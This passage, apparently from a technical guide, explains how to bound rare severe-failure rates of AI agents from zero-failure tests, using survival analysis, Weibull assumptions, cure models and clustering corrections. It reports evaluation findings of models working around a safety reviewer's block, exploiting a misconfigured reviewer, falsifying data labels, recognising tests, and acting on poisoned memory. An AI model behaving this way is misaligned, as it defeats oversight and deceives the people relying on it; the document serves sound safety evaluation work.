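Failures and trials also have to be counted in the same unit. Kaur describes a result from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the card supports a rate per prompt but not a rate per response. The rate per response matters more to users because they receive responses. A report on multi-session tests would have the same problem if it gave the number of failed campaigns alongside the number of sessions.

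*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a zero-failure result that is easier to interpret. In a 2025 study of anti-scheming training by Schoen and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini produced no cases of misgrading in 2,800 complete runs (rollouts). The upper bound on its misgrading rate is about 0.11%. If these runs had been campaigns with the office agent, the developer would have been 195 short of the 2,995 needed.

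OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0% on a test in which a second model has just blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. The agent fails if it retries something similar or finds a way around the block. Astra never failed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, failed in 5% of runs and exploited a badly configured reviewer in 0.3%. The card gives these results as percentages, but Sol's 0.3% implies at least 286 runs, since one case in fewer runs would round to 0.4% or more. If Astra also had only 286 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%. With 10,000 runs, the limit would be 0.03%.

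The card's table of tests in simulated workplaces has more entries of "0.0%", again without the number of runs. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.0% can mean no failures or any rate below 0.05%, which is half the office developer's target. Such a figure should be reported with an upper bound, as one pair of entries shows. Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without a policy on asking for confirmation and 0.3% with one. Telling an agent to stop and ask is unlikely to cause disruptions, so it is more likely that the true rate without the policy was also above zero.

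The card does give counts elsewhere. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, an observed rate of 0.17% with an upper bound of about 0.25%. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. These bounds do not account for two problems. Astra often showed in its reasoning that it knew it was being tested, which is partly why Apollo did not regard low rates in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI also cautions that zero failures in its own tests do not show that the model will respect every restriction in other settings.

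### Why two clean records cannot rank two agents

If the old and new versions of an agent each complete n campaigns without a failure, the result doesn't show which version is safer. If their campaign failure probabilities are a and b, the probability of this result is (1 − a)^n × (1 − b)^n, which stays the same when a and b are swapped.

A longer record without failures doesn't show that an agent is safer, either. An agent that never fails gets an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate after 2,995 campaigns. An agent that fails in 1 campaign in 10,000 has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure, and its upper bound would then be lower, at 0.03%, only because its developer tested it more. A Bayesian analysis could produce an estimate for each agent, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions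 when no event has occurred.

Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem with two versions of Qwen3-8B, one of which they had trained to write more secure code. The task was to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. 2,000 rollouts per version typically produced no failures, which they point out does not give a failure rate. They needed a few hundred thousand rollouts in total to show that the trained version failed less often.

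A handful of failures is also not enough to rank two agents. If two equally safe agents run the same number of campaigns, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. The chance that all the failures come from a particular agent is then 1 in 16 with four failures, and it first falls below 5% with five.

Comparing two failure rates takes far more testing than bounding one. Kaur calculates that a test needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, while 299 prompts without a failure are enough to put an upper bound of 1% on one model's rate. For a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the same formula gives about 37,000 campaigns, or 740,000 sessions, per agent.

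Some comparisons in the Astra card have enough failures to be informative. In Apollo's test, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, a difference far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model redo the final turn in a simulated environment, and used a monitor to grade misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. If the models were equally prone to such behaviour and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. Neither model received a level 4 flag, so the test can't rank them on the most serious behaviour. The upper bound on the rate of level 4 flags is about 1 in 18,000 tasks for both models.

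### A lower bound that holds with certainty

When a test produces no failures, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the failure rate is zero, so sampling can't distinguish a very rare failure from an impossible one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find a lower limit above zero. It takes the upper limit from the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval but finds the lower limit by search instead of sampling.

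A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. All its possible replies to a prompt form a tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The search extends one branch at a time. When a partial reply is already harmful, the search adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops extending it. These harmful branches don't overlap, so the total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful reply. Unlike a 95% confidence limit, this lower limit has no 5% chance of error, though it does depend on the grader's definition of harm.

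The tree is far too large to search in full. Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies and compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets. They treat this difference as the harmful direction and favour branches that are probable and close to it. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less harm and the limit is lower but still valid.

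In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and put the probability between zero and about 5%. The search showed the probability was at least 6 in 10 million under the most favourable settings. For Microsoft's Phi-4, on a similar prompt, the best lower limit was about 3 in 100 trillion.

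These results prove that harmful replies are possible, and the search produces examples that developers can use in further training. But the upper limit is no tighter than before, and in the Llama experiment it was about 80,000 times the lower limit. The office developer needs an upper limit to support the claim, because a lower limit could only refute it, and only if it exceeded 1 in 1,000.

One requirement of the search method is that harm is permanent, so nothing written later can make a harmful reply harmless. Whole campaigns meet this requirement well, because a campaign that contains a severe action is scored as a failure whatever the agent does next.

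The other requirements are harder to meet. The method starts from a fixed prompt, whereas an office campaign also depends on incoming mail, user requests and tool results. The developer would have to fix all of these or know their probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts, which would remove part of this difficulty. The search also needs the model's token probabilities and internal activations, which users of a hosted model usually can't get.

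Length is probably the most serious obstacle. The experiments capped replies at 128 tokens. If each token on a branch has a probability of 0.9, a 128-token branch has a probability of about 1 in 700,000, and a 10,000-token branch about 1 in 10^458. A campaign could easily be longer than that, and its failures would be spread over a vast number of slightly different wordings. Finding a few of them would give a valid lower limit on the probability of failure, but one too small to be useful. The method looks more practical for a single decision, such as whether an agent with a given memory and request begins its next action with an unauthorised payment.

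## How long each campaign must run

The 2,995 clean campaigns in the developer's plan total 59,900 sessions. The developer could instead divide the same number of sessions into 11,980 five-session campaigns, each taking a quarter of the time. Whether the short campaigns would be as informative depends on when failures happen.

If the hazard is the same in every session, the two designs are equally informative. An agent with hazard h completes 59,900 sessions without a failure with probability (1 − h)^59,900, however the developer divides them into campaigns. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), written for engineers who test components and materials, gives the general rule that when the hazard is constant, testers may exchange units for time on test as long as the total time stays the same.

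If failures can't happen before session 15, all 11,980 short campaigns will show no failures, however often the agent fails later. The next table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in three designs of 59,900 sessions each. The agent in every column fails in 1 in 1,000 campaigns of 20 sessions, but the timing of the failures differs between columns.

| Design | Constant hazard | Fails only in session 1 | Fails only in session 15 |
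|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 campaigns of 20 sessions | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 11,980 campaigns of 5 sessions | 95% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 1,497 campaigns of 20 and 5,992 of 5 | 95% | over 99.9% | 78% |

Short campaigns are more likely to catch the agent when failures come early, because they put it through more first sessions. But only the full-length design has a 95% chance of catching the agent regardless of when failures occur, so it alone supports the developer's claim without an assumption about the hazard.

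*Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes how General Electric stopped testing a refrigerator compressor too early in the 1980s. The accelerated test, which used harsh conditions to bring failures forward, ended after one year with no failures. The first compressor failed after 1.5 years. By 1987 more than a million were in service, virtually all of which would have failed early, and replacing them cost over $450 million.

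### Combining campaigns of different lengths

Campaigns in real tests often differ in length, because money runs out or a simulated mail server crashes. Survival analysis has a standard way to combine them. A campaign is *censored* if it ended, or the testers stopped it, before any failure was seen. If it stopped after session 10, the tester knows only that it had no failure in the first ten sessions.

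Suppose the developer tests a less reliable agent in 1,000 campaigns. Six fail in session 3. After session 10, the developer stops 400 of the remaining campaigns, chosen at random, to save money. Three more fail in session 14 and another three in session 20.

The developer could count the 400 as clean, which gives 12 failures in 1,000 campaigns, or 1.2%. That is too low, because some of the 400 would have failed later. Leaving them out gives 12 in 600, or 2.0%, which is too high, because it discards 400 campaigns that survived the early sessions but keeps all the early failures.

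The better method uses each campaign for as long as it lasted. At each session the developer counts the campaigns *at risk*, meaning those that reached the session without an earlier failure, and divides the failures in that session by this number. The result is an estimate of the hazard. Multiplying the estimated chances of getting through each session gives the *Kaplan–Meier curve*, the estimated share of campaigns still without a failure after session t:

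S(t) = [1 − d(1)/r(1)] × [1 − d(2)/r(2)] × … × [1 − d(t)/r(t)]

Here d is the number of failures in a session and r is the number at risk. Only sessions with failures change the product.

| Session | At risk | Failures | Estimated hazard | Share without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.60% | 99.4% |
| 14 | 594 | 3 | 0.51% | 98.9% |
| 20 | 591 | 3 | 0.51% | 98.4% |

The estimated campaign failure probability is therefore 1.6%. If the 400 stopped campaigns had continued, we would expect about four more failures, for a total of 16 in 1,000.

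The method assumes that whether a campaign is stopped early is unrelated to how likely it was to fail. Stopping campaigns at random or on a schedule fixed in advance satisfies this assumption. If a tester ends campaigns when the agent starts to behave oddly, the censored campaigns are the ones that were most likely to fail, and the curve understates the risk of failure. Crashes can cause the same bias if they tend to happen when the agent's memory is in a bad state.

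### Bounds for each session

If no campaign fails, the Kaplan–Meier curve stays at 100% and doesn't show the uncertainty. The rule of three still works for each session separately. If r campaigns reach a session and none fails in it, the upper bound on that session's hazard is about 3/r. With 2,995 campaigns without a failure, the bound is about 0.1% for each of the 20 sessions.

The upper bound on the chance of failure is 0.1% for a whole campaign, the same as for each session. Adding the 20 session bounds would give 2%, which is too high because each bound allows for the highest hazard that could plausibly have gone unnoticed in that session. Any one session could have that hazard, but an agent that had it in all 20 would complete 2,995 campaigns without a failure only about once in 10^26 tests.

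The sum is also less reliable than it looks, because each of the 20 bounds has a 5% chance of error and the chance that at least one is wrong can be well above 5%. A standard correction allows each bound a twentieth of the permitted error, which raises each bound to about 6/r and the sum to 4%. The session bounds are still useful for showing where a test is weak.

In the mixed design above, 7,489 campaigns reach session 5 but only 1,497 go further. If none of them fails, the bound on the hazard is 0.04% in each of the first five sessions and 0.2% in each later session. The bound on the campaign failure probability is also 0.2%, because the agent might fail only in session 20, which only 1,497 campaigns test. Without an assumption about the hazard, campaigns that stop before the horizon do not tighten the zero-failure bound for the whole campaign.

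### Hazards in a 20-step agent experiment

When there are enough failures, a tester can also ask which conditions raise the hazard. *Discrete-time hazard regression* does this by turning each run into a series of rows, one per step, each marked 1 if the first failure happened there and 0 if not. The tester then fits

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = a(t) + effects of the test conditions

where a(t) is a separate baseline for each step. A condition multiplies the odds of failure, h/(1 − h), by the same factor at every step. A run that ends without a failure contributes only zeros, so censoring needs no special treatment.

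Bogdanov and colleagues applied this to their 84,540 runs of the 20-step task, in which the agent must wait for a larger reward. The eight models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Compared with telling the agent to act as an adult, telling it to act as a child multiplied the odds of failure at each step by 8.65, and telling it to act as an elderly person multiplied them by 5.60. Letting agents see what others had chosen made almost no difference.

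Their results also show how much test length can matter. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the hazard peaked early and rose again between steps 14 and 19. A 10-step test would have missed the second rise, and the falling hazard after the first peak would have made later failures seem less likely than they were.

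The regression fits this finding poorly because its pooled version gives all eight models the same baseline a(t), shifted up or down, although their curves have different shapes. The shapes also depend on the prompts. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the assigned personas, the early peak shrank, and nearly all agents waited until the end. The overall failure rate of 17.6% is a smaller problem. It seems to be an average over experimental conditions, whereas the 14,025 recorded failures are 16.6% of the runs.

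The regression is of little use for the office agent until something fails. The best-fitting baseline for a session with no failures is minus infinity, which corresponds to a hazard of zero.

### Trading length for number

Engineers who can't test for the full required life often assume a shape for the hazard. The usual choice is the *Weibull distribution*, in which the probability of failure by time t is

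F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

The scale η sets how long units last, and the shape β sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if β is 1, falls if β is less than 1, and rises if β is more than 1. At β = 2 it rises linearly, much like the hazard of an agent that changes gradually.

The probability that n campaigns of length t are all clean is exp[−n(t/η)^β]. For N campaigns that run to the full horizon T, it is exp[−N(T/η)^β]. The two tests are equally strict when these probabilities match, which requires n × t^β = N × T^β, and so

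n = N × (T/t)^β

Half-length campaigns must therefore be 2^β times as numerous. The table applies this to the developer's 2,995 campaigns of 20 sessions.

| Shape β | Campaigns of 5 sessions | Campaigns of 10 sessions | Campaigns of 40 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,980 | 5,990 | 1,498 |
| 2 | 47,920 | 11,980 | 749 |
| 3 | 191,680 | 23,960 | 375 |

At shape 1, where the hazard is constant, changing the campaign length doesn't change the total number of sessions needed. At shape 3, halving the length requires eight times as many campaigns and four times as many sessions in total. Doubling the length at shape 3 reduces the requirement to 375 campaigns, or 15,000 sessions. But if the hazard is actually constant, an agent that fails in 1 in 1,000 campaigns of 20 sessions has a 47% chance of passing that test, rather than the 5% the developer meant to allow.

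Assuming a constant hazard is conservative only if the test runs longer than the required life. In that case, a product that wears out needs less testing, which is why ASTM calls the assumption conservative. In one of the ASTM guide's own examples, a plan that allows one failure needs 38 devices if each is tested for the full life. If each is tested for half that time, the plan needs 75 devices at shape 1 (constant hazard), 296 at shape 3 and 37,805 at shape 10. A cautious plan for a shortened test therefore assumes a high shape.

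Engineers can often justify their choice of shape from experience. According to ASTM, many companies have repeatedly found a shape between 1.5 and 2 for a common kind of bearing damage, and metal fatigue in aerospace parts commonly has a shape between 4.5 and 6. Nobody has a comparable record for severe actions by office agents. Even if one existed, it would probably not carry over between agents, since a change to the memory system can change when failures occur.

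Data from a test with no failures can't be used to estimate the shape β. For any β, a large enough η makes the probability of no failures as close to 1 as one likes, so every β fits equally well. *Design of Reliability Tests*, ReliaSoft's software manual on planning such tests, warns that a zero-failure test can't reveal whether the assumption about the failure rate was wrong.

Even after a few failures, predictions for longer running times can depend heavily on the assumed shape. Meeker describes 1,703 bearing cages in aircraft engines, of which six had failed when the oldest had run for 2,220 hours. The designers had specified that no more than 10% should fail by 8,000 hours. From fitted curves, Meeker estimates that 10% would fail by about 6,500 hours if the shape is 1.5, and by about 2,600 hours if it is 3. Both estimates miss the specification, but they imply very different schedules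 for replacing the parts.

The formula also fails if there is a silent period before any failure is possible. With s silent sessions, the clock effectively starts at s, and the required number becomes

n = N × [(T − s)/(t − s)]^β

If the office agent has a silent period of eight sessions, during which it can't fail, a 10-session campaign includes only two sessions in which it can. The developer then needs 17,970 campaigns at shape 1 and 646,920 at shape 3. If the silent period lasts 14 sessions, no number of 10-session campaigns is enough. Meeker accepts models with a silent period when engineers know that one exists, but cautions that fitting them can give overly optimistic results. The office agent's stored item that matters only at month end has a known silent period of 19 sessions.

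All of this favours running every campaign to the horizon, unless the developer has a way to start from saved late states.

### Have the failures really stopped?

A developer who wants to make a claim beyond session 20 might run longer campaigns and look for the point where failures stop. Many campaigns may never fail, perhaps because no harmful item entered the agent's memory. Medical statisticians have studied this situation since 1949, because some cancer patients are cured and others relapse. Their *cure models* assume that a proportion p of subjects is susceptible and the rest will never have the event. The probability of an event by time t is then p × F(t), where F(t) is the probability that a susceptible subject has the event by time t.

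In such data the Kaplan–Meier curve falls and then levels off. If the study was long enough, the level part estimates the share that will never fail. Otherwise it may only mean that the remaining failures have yet to happen. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classic set of 121 breast cancer patients. The curve levels off at about 90 months, but one patient died at 120.6 months. The estimated cured share is 30%, with an interval from 19% to 48%.

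Follow-up is *sufficient* in the strict sense if the study lasts at least as long as the longest time a susceptible subject can take to fail. Maller and Zhou devised a test for this in the 1990s. It counts the failures in a window that ends at the last failure and is as long as the gap between that failure and the end of the study. If failures were still arriving at a similar rate after the window, some should have occurred in the gap too. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, give the approximate p-value as (1 − m/n)^n, where n is the number of subjects and m is the number of failures in the window, including the last one. This is close to e^(−m), so three failures are just enough to reject insufficient follow-up at the 5% level.

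Suppose 1,000 office campaigns run for 30 sessions, and the last failure comes in session 22. The gap between the last failure and the end of the campaigns is eight sessions, so the developer counts the failures in sessions 15 to 22. Five failures would give a p-value of 0.7%, and the developer would conclude that the campaigns had run long enough.

Maller and Zhou noted that their test can wrongly declare follow-up sufficient more often than its stated error rate. The problem is worse for agents whose failures have several causes. If a few campaigns fail by session 8 and the developer stops at session 19, the test will declare follow-up sufficient because a long gap follows the cluster of failures. But the month-end failures in session 20 have a different cause and can't be predicted from the earlier ones.

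Yuen and Musta find the strict definition unrealistic because a very late relapse is usually possible. They call follow-up practically sufficient if a susceptible subject's chance of failing after the study ends is below a small threshold, such as 1%. Their test assumes that late failures do not become more frequent over time, and the user must name a time by which almost all failures would have happened. The test then checks whether the failure rate at the end of the study is low enough to leave less than a 1% chance of failure between then and the named time. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) covers grouped data, which could suit a comparison of several memory systems.

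Even the relaxed standard is hard to meet when failures are rare. In the earlier example, 1.6% of campaigns had failed by session 20. If the developer thinks 60 sessions would be ample, the failure rate at session 20 must be below 1% of 1.6%, spread over the remaining 40 sessions. That is about 1 campaign in 250,000 per session, which is too low to confirm with a few hundred campaigns.

A test of whether campaigns ran long enough needs observed failures. Maller and colleagues set aside the case where every observation is censored because they consider it ambiguous. The office developer hopes for this result, but a record with no failures through session 20 can't show that session 20 was late enough to stop.

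### A rule from drug testing

Drug regulators face the same choice between many short observations and a few long ones. ICH, the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, set a rule for it in *Population Exposure* (1995). The guideline covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to take a new drug in total, usually 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists the guideline as current.

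The numbers agree with the rule of three. The guideline says that if none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event in a year, the true one-year rate is reasonably sure to be no more than 3%. The exact formula gives 2.95%. The six-month group is meant to reveal delayed events that affect 0.5% to 5% of patients. At 0.5%, the chance of seeing at least one such event is 78% with 300 patients and 95% with 600. If none of 1,500 patients has an event, the upper bound on the rate is 0.2%. Under the guideline, trials aren't expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

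The one-year bound is therefore 15 times weaker than the bound for the whole group. ICH accepts this because evidence suggested that most adverse events first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months. It asks for more patients or longer treatment if animal studies, related drugs or other evidence give reason to expect late harm.

An agent with persistent memory would fall under that exception, because experiments have shown stored instructions taking effect in later sessions. The developer therefore has no good reason to assume that most failures come early. The practical case for the tapered design is also weaker, because a year of treatment takes a year, whereas a simulated office can run a month of sessions as fast as the agent can work. If the developer followed the drug rule and ran 1,500 short campaigns but only 100 to the horizon, observing no failures would bound the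 campaign failure probability at 3%, which is 30 times the target.

### Choosing the length for each scenario

The developer might still want to run some scenarios longer than others. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed budget in a related problem. They have a model answer one prompt repeatedly and count the replies up to the first unsafe one. They want to give each new prompt its own lower bound, L, on this count, so that the bounds hold for at least 90% of prompts.

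One method trains a second model to predict how many replies a prompt can take before the risk of an unsafe one reaches a given level. These predictions may be badly off, so the method checks them on a separate set of calibration prompts. It estimates how often an unsafe reply came before the predicted number, then chooses the least cautious risk level that keeps this share at or below 10%. This is a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to correct a model's predictions so that the stated coverage holds even if the model is poor.

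The check takes a lot of compute because some prompts may need thousands of replies. A run that stops short of the predicted number of replies can't be used to test the prediction, and going beyond that number adds nothing to the check. Davidov and colleagues therefore either run a calibration prompt up to its predicted number, subject to a cap, or skip it. They choose at random, running each prompt with its own probability π, and weight each prompt they run by 1/π to account for those they skip.

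Large weights make the estimate unstable, so the probabilities are chosen to minimise the average weight within the budget. As long as no probability reaches 1, a prompt's probability of being run, π, is then proportional to one over the square root of the number of replies it needs. A prompt that needs 100 times as many replies as another is a tenth as likely to be run, but if it is run, it gets all the replies it needs.

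The method was tested on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, which had to complete 99,442 sentences from their first halves. An automatic classifier marked each of the experiment's roughly 30 million replies as toxic or not. The method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget. A simpler allocation that ignored differences between prompts produced invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The guarantee allows any dependence between replies to the same prompt, so in principle a tester could replace prompts with office scenarios and replies with sessions that share persistent state. The tester would have to fix the length of each campaign before seeing its results, and draw the test scenarios from the same distribution as those in use. The 90% is an average over all prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a group chosen because its bounds are unusually high. The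 developer therefore couldn't pick out the scenarios that look safest and rely on the 90% figure for them.

The method is a poor fit for the developer's target of 1 in 1,000. Its guaranteed coverage falls short of the stated level by a margin that shrinks only with the square root of the number of calibration prompts. Even with every weight equal to 1, reducing that margin to 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 21 million prompts. The rule of three gives a bound of the same size after 2,995 campaigns without a failure, provided each runs to the horizon.

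## When campaigns are not independent

A test with 2,995 clean campaigns gives a bound of 0.1% only if the campaigns are independent. Few developers would write 2,995 office scenarios by hand, so they would probably write *scenario templates*, each a task and environment from which software generates many similar campaigns. Many of a template's campaigns may fail if it includes a misleading note that can cause a failure, and perhaps none will if it doesn't. The thirtieth campaign from a template therefore adds less information than the first.

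Templates are one of several sources of dependence. Sessions within a campaign share persistent state, which is why the earlier calculations count campaigns rather than sessions. Branches, which are campaigns continued from copies of one saved state, share everything that happened before the copy. Agents in one environment can influence each other through its files and messages. All the campaigns also use the same model, so they share its faults.

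Branching makes a test more likely to miss a rare failure than running the same number of separate campaigns. In the earlier example, one office campaign in 100 picks up a bad expense rule and a tenth of those fail at the end of the month, so 3,000 separate campaigns have a 5% chance of showing no failure. If the developer instead saves 100 campaigns after session 19 and continues each one 30 times, that chance rises to 38%, mostly because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 saved memories contains the rule.

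### The design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the correlation between the results of two campaigns from the same template. When failures are rare, it is roughly the probability that a second campaign from a template fails if the first one did. If ρ is 1, a template's campaigns either all fail or all pass.

The *design effect* is the factor by which this dependence inflates the variance of an estimated failure rate. With m campaigns per template,

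design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the formula for repeated answers to one question. The variance of a template's failure count is the sum of the variances of its m campaigns and the covariances of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of campaigns. Each covariance is ρ times the variance of a single result, which gives the factor above. If templates have different numbers of campaigns, the average number per template is a reasonable value for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

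The *effective number* of campaigns is the actual number divided by the design effect. With 2,995 campaigns from 100 templates, m is 29.95. At a correlation of 0.2 the design effect is 6.8, so the effective number is about 440 and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

| Correlation | Design effect | Effective number of campaigns | Bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,995 | 0.10% |
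| 0.01 | 1.3 | 2,323 | 0.13% |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 1,224 | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 441 | 0.68% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 29.95 | 100 | 2.95% |

As the developer repeats a template, the effective number of independent campaigns it provides approaches 1/ρ, a limit Bay and Yearick call the correlation ceiling. At a correlation of 0.2, a template never counts as more than five independent campaigns, so more repeats can't bring the bound from 100 templates below about 0.6%.

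At a correlation of 1, each template either always fails or never fails, so repeat runs add no information. If none of a hundred templates fails, the upper bound on the share of failing templates is about 3%, whether the developer runs each one once or a thousand times.

### Correlations in AI evaluations

Survey statisticians have used the design effect since the 1960s, but AI evaluators were slow to adopt such corrections. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists already used. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the average score. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, it adds the product of their deviations from the average, divided by the square of the number of questions. If answers to related questions tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard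 error grows.

Miller applied this to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which implies a design effect of about 9 and a correlation of roughly 0.5. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements these methods for the output of common evaluation programs.

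Later studies report correlations directly. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had correlations of 0.872 to 0.914 across 30 models, so 45 such questions gave little more information than one.

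*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 for agents that attempted tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, 64 times each. The lowest came from GPT-4o on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded only 6.6% of the time, so results can cluster noticeably even when the event of interest is uncommon. But all these figures describe right and wrong answers, and severe unauthorised actions could cluster more or less strongly.

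The correction changes when a developer compares two agents on the same templates. A hard template then affects both agents, so the comparison can cancel part of its effect. *Who Gets Named* points out that the usual design effect would correct such a comparison in the wrong direction.

### Estimating the correlation when nothing fails

The usual estimate of ρ compares how much results vary between templates with how much they vary within them. If no campaign fails, both kinds of variation are zero. Whatever the value of ρ, a low enough failure rate makes zero failures almost certain, so the data can't distinguish a ρ of 0.01 from a ρ of 0.9. Clustered standard errors don't help because they are also zero.

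The choice of unit can greatly change the upper limit on an event rate. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, reports an experiment with no events in 141 trials. The upper end of a two-sided interval was 2.65% if the trials were treated as independent, but 29.9% if only the nine distinct configurations were counted.

The developer can estimate the correlation from pilot data on a commoner failure, such as sending a calendar invitation without asking. If a share p of campaigns fail, the probability of a second failure after a first, in the same template, is p + ρ(1 − p). Suppose 5% of pilot campaigns contain the minor failure, but the share is 24% among second campaigns whose template failed the first time. The correlation is then 0.2. With more than two campaigns per template, Bay and Yearick use an estimator based on all of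 them:

ρ = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1) × W]

Here B and W are the mean squares between and within templates, as in an analysis of variance. The weakest assumption is that severe failures cluster as minor ones do. If minor failures come from general carelessness and severe ones from a rare kind of note, the severe ones will probably be more correlated.

Even with a good estimate of ρ, Kaur treats putting the effective number into the binomial formula as a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance. Kaur prefers a *beta-binomial model*, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and its campaigns are independent given that rate. The probability that m campaigns from one template are all clean is

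[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)]

where α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ, β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ and p is the average failure rate. For 100 templates, the bound is the value of p at which this probability, raised to the power of 100, equals 5%. With 30 campaigns per template and a correlation of 0.2, it is about 0.33%, half the figure from the design effect.

That improvement depends on the beta distribution, which can't be confirmed from a record with no failures. If most templates never fail and a few fail in about one campaign in five, the correlation is still 0.2, but the bound is 0.6%. When failures are rare, no other pattern with that correlation gives a higher bound. The design-effect figure of 0.7% is therefore slightly cautious, provided the correlation is right.

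A developer who doesn't trust any estimate of ρ can count templates instead of campaigns. The bound from 100 clean templates is 3%. Reaching 0.1% takes 2,995 independently drawn templates, but one campaign from each is enough, whatever the value of ρ.

### When the templates are the whole target

Whether a correction is needed depends on what the developer wants to claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to adjust depends on the study design. The adjustment is justified if the researcher sampled some clusters from a larger population, because that population contains clusters missing from the sample.

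Suppose the office agent can carry out only 100 fixed procedures, uses them equally often, and has a template for each, so the templates cover the whole target population. If 30 campaigns from each template are clean, the upper bound on the average failure rate is still 0.1%, because differences between templates can only make a clean record less likely for a given average. The upper bound for any one procedure, based on its 30 campaigns alone, is nearly 10%.

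*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks with three runs each, calculates uncertainty in two ways. One calculation resamples both the tasks and the runs, so it accounts for the possibility of different tasks. The other holds the tasks fixed and gives an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the overall score. That interval describes how much the score might change if the agent repeated the same tasks, so it can't support a claim about new ones.

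Ordinary office work has no fixed list of tasks, so the developer's templates have to represent a wider population. The design effect assumes that the developer drew them at random from that population. A hundred templates written by one engineer may all omit the same awkward situation, and no correction for clustering can fix that. Templates can also differ less than their labels suggest. In one of Leong's tests, 36 nominal scenarios had only two distinct versions because the program ignored the other settings.

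### Dividing a budget between templates and repeats

If a new template takes no more resources to run than another repeat, adding templates is better than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

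A realistic office template needs a mailbox, expense records and a way to detect failures, so it may cost much more than a campaign. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives the best number of repeats:

m = √[(cost of a template / cost of a campaign) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a template costs as much as 25 campaigns and the correlation is 0.2, the best m is √(25 × 4), or 10. The next table compares ways to split a budget equal to the cost of 5,500 campaigns between templates and campaigns.

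| Campaigns per template | Templates | Total campaigns | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
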